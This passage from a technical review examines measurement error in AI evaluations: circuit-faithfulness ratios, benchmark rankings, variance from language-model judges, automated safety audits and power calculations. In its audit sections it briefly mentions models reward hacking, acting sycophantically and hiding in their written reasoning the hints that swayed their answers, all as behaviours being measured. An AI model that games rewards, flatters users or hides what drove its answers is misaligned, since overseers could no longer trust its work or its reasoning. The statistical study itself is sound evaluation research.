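The last term accounts for errors that A and B share, which partly cancel. As B approaches zero, σ_B/B grows without limit and the approximation fails. The SCR metric for SAEs is also a ratio of two differences, so it has the same weakness.

Wu and colleagues found one prompt whose unfaithfulness rose from 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit to around 80 with a larger one, even though adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model. They showed that the worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero. Before division by that effect, the difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The extreme scores therefore came mostly from the division and didn't show that the circuit had failed badly.

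In an invented example that averages over four prompts, the circuit misses the full model's effect by 0.05 on each prompt.

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6.00 |

The mean of the four ratios is 2.17, which suggests a very unfaithful circuit. Dividing the sum of the circuit's effects by the sum of the model's gives 1.41/1.51, or 0.93. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the sums, partly because circuit discovery also sums scores over prompts. That seems right for ranking methods, but a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest could score a perfect 1 because the errors cancel. Researchers should therefore also report the average absolute difference between the circuit's effect and the model's on each prompt.

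### Parts, conditions and repeats for circuits

A gauge study measures the same part under different conditions. Here, the part can be a finished circuit and the condition can be the method of overwriting the rest of the model. Méloux and colleagues' tables allow one such comparison. They found the same six edges for the right-person task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct under two settings, but the circuit error was 0.69 when the other edges were filled with corrupted values and 0.82 when they were filled with a type of average. Since the circuit was the same, it can't explain the difference of 0.13.

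If the object being measured is a discovery method, each repeat has to find a new circuit from new prompts and then score it. Each circuit is then one sample of what the method can find, just as a trained SAE is one sample of what its training recipe can produce. If the claim is that the method explains a task however someone phrases it, the prompt template also becomes a condition. A crossed design would run every method on every template with every way of overwriting activations.

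The bootstrap results give a rough estimate of σ_g for this second kind of study, though it covers only variation from the choice of prompts. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the standard deviation of circuit error was about 0.024. If two methods were each tested once on separate samples, their errors would have to differ by about 0.07 to be distinguishable from sampling noise. The six settings with errors of 0.19 and 0.20 are too close to separate, but the seventh, at 0.41, clearly differs from them.

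The Jaccard index doesn't fit easily into the gauge formulas. It describes a pair of circuits, so it has no true value for each part and no σ_p. Researchers could report it next to σ_g, since a method may have a very repeatable faithfulness score and still select different edges every time.

### Rankings on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, ranks circuit discovery methods on four tasks and four language models. It measures faithfulness for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that strengthen the behaviour. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so the best score is 0, which means the circuits match the full model at every size.

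*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on MIB. Its results tables give no standard errors, and the leading CMD scores are often only 0.01 or 0.02 apart. On the right-person task in GPT-2 small, for example, three entries scored 0.02, while two others and three of the baselines scored 0.03. One task has 50 prompts in its private test set, compared with 1,000 for the right-person task. If results varied equally across prompts in both tasks, the standard error for the smaller set would be about 4.5 times as large. All methods are tested on the same prompts, so some of the error cancels when they are compared, but readers can't tell how much from the published scores.

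Large differences in score are reliable enough. Randomly chosen circuits, for example, had CMD scores of 0.68 to 0.75 on these models, far worse than any good method's. Arad and colleagues say no entry is a clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric.

An entry's score also depends on the model. One entry scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Three of the baselines, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, have CMD scores for all 11 combinations of model and task, with averages of 0.075, 0.068 and 0.095. In a rough gauge calculation with the methods as parts and the combinations as conditions, the mean square is 0.0020 for methods and 0.0027 for the interaction. Because the first is smaller than the second, the estimate of σ_p², the variance between methods, is negative, and the number of distinct categories (ndc) is zero.

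The three methods may still differ on individual models. With one score per combination, the interaction includes both random error and real differences in how well a method suits a model. But the scores give no grounds for ranking the three in general. Adding a weaker version of EAP, which averages 0.191, raises the ndc to about 0.9, another case of a weak method making a benchmark appear better at distinguishing between methods.

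Later work has reused MIB's scores without measuring their error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement for the gradient step in EAP and EAP-IG, and takes the CMD scores for existing methods from the original MIB paper. This saves computing time, but differences in software or prompt sample between the two sets of runs can make the new method look better or worse than it is. Reusing SAEBench's published scores carries the same risk.

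## Metrics and safety benchmarks scored by language models

A circuit's faithfulness score is calculated from a model's outputs. Automated explanation scores and many safety benchmarks instead rely on a language model as the judge, which can introduce several kinds of measurement error.

### From an answer to a score

To grade an answer, a program puts it into a prompt with the original question and a grading rubric. The judge model replies, often reasoning first, and the program extracts the verdict. Some judges answer yes or no, some give a mark on a scale, and some choose the better of two answers. The benchmark averages the verdicts over all its items.

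*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a rubric of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. A clear refusal scores 1, a refusal that leaks some hedged help scores 2 to 4, partial assistance scores 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help scores 8 to 10. Two careful judges could easily disagree about where hedged help ends and partial assistance begins. The score reflects the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation, so a harsh reading of a single message can decide it.

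Automated explanation scores are less exposed to this problem because a program can check the judge's predictions against the recorded activations. A weak judge therefore mostly lowers the scores of good explanations. Safety verdicts usually can't be checked this way, because there is no set of known correct answers.

Different judges apply different standards. When Anand had five openly available models score the same material, judges from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family. The wording of the prompt also affects scores, as the HarmBench study described earlier showed. A judge's replies can also vary from run to run, and a different sample of test items would give a different average even if the judge were perfect.

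The software around a model, often called its harness, is another source of error because it determines which tools the model can use and when it has to stop. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on command-line tasks and checks the results automatically, so it shows the effect of the harness without a judge. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's error bars, which include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the error bars also include variation from the choice of tasks and harness, all 16 pairs overlap. The part of the harness effect that differs between models had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. This alone gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of about 5 points (a derived figure).

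Judges sometimes return no verdict. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) averaged two judges' ratings of 893 safety audit transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about weapons of mass destruction or hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. When only one judge rated a transcript, its rating became the score. If Opus 5 typically rated transcripts one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, those it declined would score half a point lower than if both judges had rated them. Anand found that some judges silently returned empty replies when their output limit was too low.

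### Perfect repeatability at temperature zero

At a temperature of 1, a language model picks each token at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token.

Messing notes that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. Suppose that for one borderline answer, judge A gives "unsafe" a probability of 55% and "safe" 45%, and judge B gives the reverse. At temperature zero, A always returns "unsafe" and B always returns "safe". A researcher who uses only judge A and runs it 100 times will find perfect agreement and may conclude that the verdict is reliable. At temperature 1, A's verdicts would split roughly 55 to 45, which would at least show that the case was close.

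In practice, a language model judge doesn't always repeat its own verdicts. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed for choosing language models for business software. In one application, which converts code from one database system to another, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature zero. When two verdicts are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the server's arithmetic can change which one the judge gives.

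If that 16.2% is the rate at which two verdicts on the same item disagree, the variance of a single verdict around its item's long-run average is half that rate. On a benchmark of 400 items, the judge's inconsistency would then add a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points to one model's score and 2 points to the gap between two models. That is tolerable when the gap is large, but researchers who assume that temperature zero removes the noise will leave this error out.

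In another test by Grynets and colleagues, a judge graded the relevance of answers twice from identical source material, and its average scores were 0.49 and 0.41. They concluded that an earlier gap between two systems, 0.834 against 0.519, was noise. The judge's inconsistency doesn't fully explain that gap, which is nearly four times the difference between the two gradings. However, the gap came from only six cases, which is reason enough to distrust it.

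When a language model scores the same answer repeatedly on a scale, its scores can vary a lot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance due to differences between answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values correspond to a number of distinct categories (ndc) of about 1.6 and 2.6, so neither judge could reliably sort single answers into more than two groups. Pooling both judges, the paper attributes 44.7% of the variance to noise in their replies. This is higher than the noise share for either judge alone (42% and 23%), probably because the pooled figure also includes the difference in leniency between them.

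### Where the error in AILuminate comes from

Messing's study of AILuminate compares these sources in one experiment. After dropping three refusals, Messing had 141 items, each a prompt with a response from one of the four models. Three judges labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

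Messing then estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of the benchmark's average score.

| Source | Share of the variance of the mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | One judge is more lenient on everything |
| Item by judge | 16.7% | One judge objects to a particular response |
| Prompt by judge | 12.4% | A new wording makes one judge stricter but not another |
| Repeats | Under 0.5% | The same judge changes its verdict |

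Most of the remaining 27% comes from other sources, such as the choice of items. Running the same judge again would therefore reveal almost none of the error. Repeats probably matter so little because most of the responses were clearly safe and the noise averages out over many verdicts.

In a single verdict, item-by-judge disagreement has about 54 times the variance of a judge's general leniency, calculated from the published shares (141 × 16.7 ÷ 43.8). Averaging over 141 items largely removes the effect of a judge's objections to particular responses, but not its leniency, which affects every item. An April 2026 version of Messing's paper names item-by-judge disagreement as the largest source, at 43.9% of the total variance. The similarity to the 43.8% in the table is a coincidence, since the two figures describe different sources and quantities. Item-by-judge disagreement matters most to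 someone who uses a judge to filter individual responses, while leniency matters more to someone who publishes an overall safety rate.

None of these shares is precise. With only three judges, the estimate of how much judges differ is so rough that the 95% range for the judge's share runs from about 17% to 97% if the other sources stay fixed. The shares also depend on the statistical model. When the April version repeated its analysis on the log-odds scale, which is often used for yes-or-no data, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for another benchmark, especially one where fewer responses are obviously safe.

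### More items, worse intervals

Messing found that the usual standard error was 53% to 70% too small across the safety and ideology applications because it leaves out variation from the judge and the wording. Adding items makes the understatement worse.

If the usual standard error on AILuminate is 53% too small, quadrupling the number of items makes it at least 71% too small. The usual standard error halves, but the judge and prompt-by-judge components, which together make up 56.2% of the variance, don't shrink. Even if the rest of the variance falls to a quarter, the true standard error is still √(0.562 + 0.438/4), or 82%, of its original size. With an unlimited number of items, the usual standard error would fall to zero, but the true one would remain at 75% or more of its original size.

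Messing demonstrated the effect with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Three judges scored every match under five prompt wordings, and simulations drew samples of different sizes. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. With 100 matches, the usual 95% interval from a single combination contained the target about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the value for that one combination instead of the average over all 15.

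Anand's benchmarks give a similar result for differences between models. Error bars that accounted only for the choice of items were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

### Is the written reasoning faithful?

Researchers who monitor AI systems often read a model's written reasoning, so they want to know whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. This property is also called faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness score of a circuit. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much the measured rate of faithfulness depends on the scoring method.

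Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and measured how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4% when Young used a list of 38 text patterns, 82.6% when a panel of three judges also reviewed the remaining cases, and 69.7% when a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was used instead.

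The 95% interval is 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet. Each interval is less than two points wide, but they are 11 points apart. All the judges ran at temperature zero.

The disagreement was largest for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to please. The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Only the pipeline found one in 883 cases, and only Sonnet in two. A typical disputed passage mentions the professor's suggestion, describes working through the chemistry independently, and arrives at the same answer. A text pattern counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet classified the hint as not being a reason for the answer.

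Young argues that this is a difference between two definitions, not measurement error. That fits the largest gap, where the text patterns alone had already found an acknowledgement in 96.8% of cases, so the difference was mostly between word matching and a language model's judgment. It fits the pipeline's judges less well, because the companion study *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Sonnet received the same instructions as they did, though it could read up to 8,000 characters of the reasoning and they could read only 4,000. Either way, when two papers each publish a "faithfulness rate" without agreeing on a definition, a reader's comparison of the rates could be off by the whole difference.

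### Automated audits

In an automated behavioural audit, one language model plays the user and invents a situation that might lead the target model to misbehave. A judge then scores the transcript. Petri, a widely used tool for these audits, scores from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding tasks with two auditors and two targets. Their first judge refused so often that they replaced it with the average of three others. These three agreed moderately on harmful compliance, reward hacking (cheating on a task) and sycophancy, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement on the realism of the scenarios was no higher than 0.15. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the realism ratings, the same effect that lowers ndc when the parts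 are nearly identical.

The auditor's background material affected scores far more than this level of disagreement might suggest. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 for reward hacking over 20 audits. When the auditor also received transcripts of Grok's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average was 6.1. In follow-up audits, a short summary of that benchmark, without any transcripts, produced most of the increase. Across the main combinations of auditor and material, Grok's average ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, almost the whole scale. Much of this variation reflects real differences in Grok's behaviour between scenarios, so a single average describes the model poorly, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix that.

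A large number of audits can also give a false impression of precision. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with four versions fine-tuned on differently filtered chat data, using GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. The original model averaged 2.82 for concerning behaviour, and the fine-tuned versions averaged between 2.91 and 3.04. Each average covers 1,500 audits, with 100 scenarios for each of 15 kinds of failure, and the paper warns that scores within a kind resemble each other. If the differences from the original model had a correlation of 0.05 within each kind, the 1,500 audits would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 2.4 times the value given by the formula for independent audits.

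### When does the judge change the ranking?

A judge that is equally lenient toward every model raises all their scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. In Anand's analysis, when the same judges score two models on the same items, the variance of the gap is, in slightly simplified form,

2 · (σ_mi²/n_i + σ_mj²/n_j + σ_e²/(n_i·n_j))

for n_i items and n_j judges. Here σ_mi² measures how much the models' relative standing varies from item to item, σ_mj² measures how much it varies from judge to judge, and σ_e² covers the rest. General leniency doesn't appear. The judge-to-judge term doesn't contain n_i, so no number of items can reduce it, and with one judge it remains at full size.

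The largest share in Messing's table, judge leniency, doesn't matter to a leaderboard as long as the same version of the same judge scores every model. It does matter when a reader compares scores from different papers, or when the organisers replace the judge and keep the old scores. The table also can't show how reliable the ranking is because, as Messing acknowledges, the analysis doesn't capture interactions between the tested model and the judge. If a judge consistently marked down one model's style, the analysis would treat this as a series of objections to individual responses. These would not average out over the items as random objections do, because they would all fall on the same model.

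Young's results show both kinds of effect. The pipeline's rate averaged 12.3 points higher than Sonnet's over the 12 models, which would not affect the ranking if the difference were the same for every model. But the pipeline's rate was 30.6 points higher for Qwen3.5-27B and 9.1 points lower for OLMo-3.1-32B. Switching from the pipeline to Sonnet moved Qwen from first to seventh and OLMo from ninth to third.

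A rough gauge calculation on these rates gives about 14 points for σ_p, the spread between models, and about 8 points for the disagreement that affects the ranking. The ndc is about 2.6 if the same classifier scores every model and 1.8 if a different classifier scores each one. Leaving out the lowest-scoring model, which was far below the others, also reduces the 2.6 to 1.8.

The conditions of an audit can change a ranking in the same way. The table gives the average sycophancy scores from Slater and colleagues' audits of two models.

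| Auditor and extra material | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | Gap (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 5.70 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, codebase | 4.10 | 5.00 | −0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, transcripts | 7.08 | 4.67 | 2.41 |
| Grok 4.5, none | 7.40 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
| Grok 4.5, codebase | 6.50 | 2.80 | 3.70 |
| Grok 4.5, transcripts | 7.62 | 2.40 | 5.22 |

DeepSeek looks more sycophantic than Grok in five of the six rows. The reversal in the other row is small enough to be chance, but the gap varies across rows more than chance would explain. Its standard deviation is about 2.3 points, more than three times what the scatter between individual audits would produce. Favouritism might explain why the gap is widest when Grok audits itself, but on reward hacking Grok drew higher scores from itself than from DeepSeek in two of the three setups.

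Anand tested for favouritism directly and found that judges' preference for their own answers explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the model-by-judge variance. Removing a model from the panel that judges it is therefore sensible but won't remove most of that variance. The order of presentation had a larger effect. In pairwise comparisons against a fixed rival, models won on average 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first. This advantage varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so even if every model's answer came first, some models would benefit more than others.

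Replacing the language-model judges with people might not help either. Anand reanalysed ratings of 16 summarisation systems and divided the variance from raters' disagreements about particular systems by the variance between the systems. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.13 for language models, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Anand cautions that the ratings covered one aspect of one dated task, and that the comparison probably favours the language models.

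## Resolving differences smaller than the error of one run

Researchers can deal with measurement error by replacing the judges or by averaging several runs. Averaging can reveal a difference smaller than the error of one run, provided that whatever causes the error varies between runs.

For two single runs with a known σ_g, the minimum reliable difference is 2.77σ_g. If each method gets the average of n independent runs, the threshold falls to

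2.77 · σ_g / √n

The threshold is 0.98σ_g with eight runs per method, just below the error of one run, and 0.28σ_g with a hundred. But if the same judge scores every run, averaging reduces only the repeat error, because the judge's bias toward one method is the same each time.

### A hundred runs with one judge or ten

In an invented example, repeat error has a standard deviation of 0.010 and the method-by-judge interaction has one of 0.004. The same judges score both methods, so general leniency cancels. For each method's average, the error variance is

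0.004² / (number of judges) + 0.010² / (number of runs)

The threshold is 2.77 times the square root of that. The last column gives the chance that a true gap of 0.006 produces a difference beyond the threshold.

| Runs per method | Judges | Error of each average | Threshold | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0108 | 0.030 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.014 | 13% |
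| 100 | 1 | 0.0041 | 0.011 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.0045 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0011 | 0.0030 | 98% |

With one judge, the threshold cannot fall below 2.77 × 0.004, or about 0.011, however many runs the laboratory does. Spreading the same hundred runs over ten judges lowers it to 0.0045. The gap of 0.006 is little more than half the error of one run, and the laboratory can expect to detect it only with several judges.

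A laboratory with one judge can't detect this floor from its own data. It would calculate a standard error of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.0028 from its hundred scores per method. With that threshold, it would find a difference between two equally good methods about 63% of the time, because it would be detecting its judge's preferences.

With ten judges, the laboratory can calculate the gap between the methods separately for each judge and estimate the error from the scatter of those ten gaps, so it doesn't need to know the error in advance. The threshold is then slightly higher, about 0.0052, because ten gaps give only a rough estimate of their scatter.

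The same floor exists with human raters. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analyses ratings of 299 students in clinical training, each rated by three people on two occasions, and attributes 59% of the variance to raters and 18% to occasions. These variances imply that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten ratings by the same person would raise that only to 0.29, while one rating from each of ten people would raise it to 0.76.

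### Pairing

Two methods scored by the same judges on the same items share some of their error, and the shared part disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If both models tend to do worse on the same questions, the covariance is positive, and the difference between their scores is less noisy than it would be if the scores were independent. Researchers account for this by calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences.

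For methods crossed with judges, pairing removes the judges' general leniency, σ_c². With n_c judges and r repeats, what remains is

Var(A − B) = 2 · (σ_pc²/n_c + σ_e²/(n_c·r))

In the earlier example of five methods and three judges, dropping the shared judge effect raises the number of distinct categories (ndc) from 1.89 to 2.16. The gain is modest because judge leniency was less than a quarter of the measurement variance. With all three judges and both repeats, pairing lowers the threshold for telling two methods apart from 0.033 to 0.028. Neighbouring methods are about 0.02 apart, so the study still can't distinguish them.

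Pairing helps more when test items vary widely in difficulty. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If only their overall scores are compared, the gap must be 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone reduces that to 8 points, as does averaging many answers to each problem. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing reduces the error from the choice of problems and averaging reduces the error from variation in the answers.

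Pairing requires each model's score on every question, which many leaderboards don't publish. When only overall scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb, based on over a hundred thousand pairs of models, is that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), for accuracy p on N questions. On 500 questions at 50% accuracy, that is about 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be at least two standard errors, or 4.4 points.

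### Does rerunning the same questions help?

Wang divides the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a benchmark reveals only prediction noise. If two models always give the same answers, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52, every rerun will reproduce that gap, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

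In paired comparisons, however, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so rerunning often helps a lot. In one case, two training runs that started from the same model were tested on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The paired gap was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5.

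Wang had the tested model answer again, whereas Messing had a judge reread a fixed response, so Wang's result does not necessarily conflict with Messing's finding that repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate. Wang's benchmarks also mark answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang acknowledges that the findings may not apply to other kinds of test. A laboratory with a judge-scored benchmark should therefore generate several responses to each prompt and have several judges read them, because repeating only one of these steps would not reduce the error from the other.

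Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, the answers no longer vary between runs, but the model gets every question with a chance above one half right and every other question wrong. This triples the variance between questions to 1/4, and repeated runs can't reduce that variance.

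Questions can also depend on each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model tends to do well or badly on a whole passage. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was about three times as large.

### Which questions does the result cover?

Whether the choice of questions counts as error depends on the claim, just as it does for judges. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks and separates two claims that people often confuse. One is about benchmark accuracy, a model's long-run score on the exact questions in the test. The other is about generalized accuracy, the score it would get on the wider population of similar questions.

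*New Report*, a web summary from NIST, states that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. More trials per question improve both estimates, and enough trials could in principle remove the error in benchmark accuracy entirely. The estimate of generalized accuracy would still have error from the choice of questions. A safety benchmark usually needs to measure generalized accuracy, since real users can't be expected to type only the prompts in the test.

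The report also recommends using a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. This regression gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. It also shows how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their answers to any given question were more consistent, but performance varied more from question to question. The pattern was reversed on the argument questions. A researcher with money for more runs should therefore favor new questions for the tables and repeated answers for the arguments.

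Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found a similar split in a multilingual question-answering test. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points across languages. Within a language, the standard deviation was about 1 point when the questions were resampled and about 0.7 when the model was rerun. An estimate based only on reruns would badly understate the uncertainty of a claim about languages in general, though not of one about only the languages tested.

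### Planning a study before paying for it

In generalizability theory, the planner of a study takes the variances from a small pilot and divides each one by the number of conditions that the main study will average over. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrates this with an essay exam in which every student answers n_t prompts and n_r raters mark every answer. The error variance for comparing students is

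σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/n_t + σ²(pr)/n_r + σ²(ptr)/(n_t·n_r)

where pt is the interaction between person and prompt, pr is the interaction between person and rater, and ptr is everything left over. For language models, the persons become models, the prompts become test items and the raters become judges.

In Brennan's invented data, the three variances are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.12. Each of the following designs needs six marks per student, but their errors differ considerably (the first, third and fourth rows are derived):

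| Prompts | Raters | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.177 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.108 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.29 |

Students' performance depends on the prompt much more than on the rater, so adding prompts helps more than adding raters. Brennan sees little benefit in using more than three raters. Adding judges would help more than adding items on a benchmark where judges disagree about particular models but the items all give similar results.

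In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) calculates a reliability of 0.74 for three prompts and two raters. The reliability rises to 0.88 if the prompts are treated as fixed, which means the result need not generalize to other prompts.

More data brings diminishing returns, even when it reduces every source of error. Brennan notes that raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more test items, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. The number of distinct categories (ndc) grows with the square root of the amount of data, so going from one category to five takes 25 times as many independent readings.

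Messing applied this kind of planning to AILuminate. The starting design had 141 items, one prompt wording and one judge. Using three wordings and three judges would take nine times as many runs and cut the standard error by 49%. If all the error were independent between runs, that many runs would cut it by 67%. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many runs as the starting design, but reduce the error by only about 5% more. Both larger designs use the same three judges, which is probably the main reason the extra runs help so little.

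These projections are for the average safety score, so the saving for a comparison between two models could be quite different.

Error also depends on how a fixed number of calls is used. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for more questions and then for more prompt wordings.

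### Correcting the multi-seed thresholds for SAEs

For sparse autoencoder (SAE) benchmarks, Chanin extends the single-run threshold to averages over S seeds per SAE:

threshold = t · s · √(2/S)

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, and t is the cut-off from the t distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The audit reports the result as roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but its formula gives 2.776 × √(2/3), or about 2.3s, for three seeds and 2.306 × √(2/5), or about 1.5s, for five. The published values match the formula without the √2, which is needed because both SAEs' averages contain error.

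| Seeds per SAE | Published threshold | Threshold from the formula | SCR with N = 500, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6s | 2.27s | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.0s | 1.46s | 0.032 |
| 10 | – | 0.94s | 0.021 |
| 20 | – | 0.64s | 0.014 |

SCR, the spurious correlation removal metric, has s = 0.022 on the large Gemma SAE. A researcher who used the published multipliers would declare two equally good SAEs different about 12% of the time with three seeds and 14% with five, instead of the intended 5%. This problem does not affect the audit's single-run thresholds.

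The formula applies when researchers recalculate s from their new runs. If they take s from the audit's five runs, the cut-off stays at 2.776 and the threshold for five seeds is about 1.8s. More evaluation seeds reduce reseed noise but not training-seed noise.

Five overall scores also give a poor estimate of s. Wang shows that the results on individual questions can give a much better one from the same runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, calculating the variance on each question and then averaging gave an estimate about 500 times less variable than the one calculated from the five overall scores. This works only if the randomness affects each question separately, as it does when a model samples its answers. It fails for training seeds, which can move the scores on many questions together.

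### Power

A threshold limits false alarms, but a study that uses one can still miss a real difference. If the true gap equals the threshold, random error puts the observed gap below it half the time. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for the threshold. For single runs, the gap needed for 80% power is about 4σ_g.

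In the example of five methods, six judges scoring each method twice would lower the threshold to just under 0.02, the gap between neighbouring methods. They would detect a gap of that size only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take twelve judges.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a benchmark needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The gap to detect is δ. The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Each model answers every question K times, and σ² is the variance of its answers to the same question. The term ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Since δ is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

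Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions if answers to the same question don't vary. This calculation uses 1/9 for ω², the variance of the difference between the two models' scores, but the example's assumptions give 1/12. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24 and ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The correct number of questions is about 727. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the corrected ω², it falls from 12.9 to 6.8. Miller's advice that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, because real answers vary.

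Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the design with a hundred runs and one judge, the true gap is 0.006, but only an observed gap above 0.011 counts as significant. Any significant result therefore overstates the size of the gap by at least 90%, and a few will favour the wrong method.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of a method, runs each once and reports the best. If all ten are equally good, the winner's score will on average be about 1.54σ_g above its true value. Messing gives the general formula as

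expected inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

which is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. In the invented example with a single-run error of 0.0108, the inflation is about 0.017, nearly three times the gap of 0.006 that the researchers hoped to detect.

The 2.77σ_g threshold is valid only for two methods chosen before anyone has seen the scores. The best and worst of ten equal methods differ by 3.1σ_g on average, so their difference exceeds the threshold more often than not. To keep the chance of any false difference among the 45 pairs at 5%, the threshold must be about 4.5σ_g.

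When the methods really differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck. In the example of five methods, where the intraclass correlation is 0.64, about 36% of the winner's lead over the average would disappear on a second measurement. The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner and its main rival with new seeds and new judges, and report only those scores.

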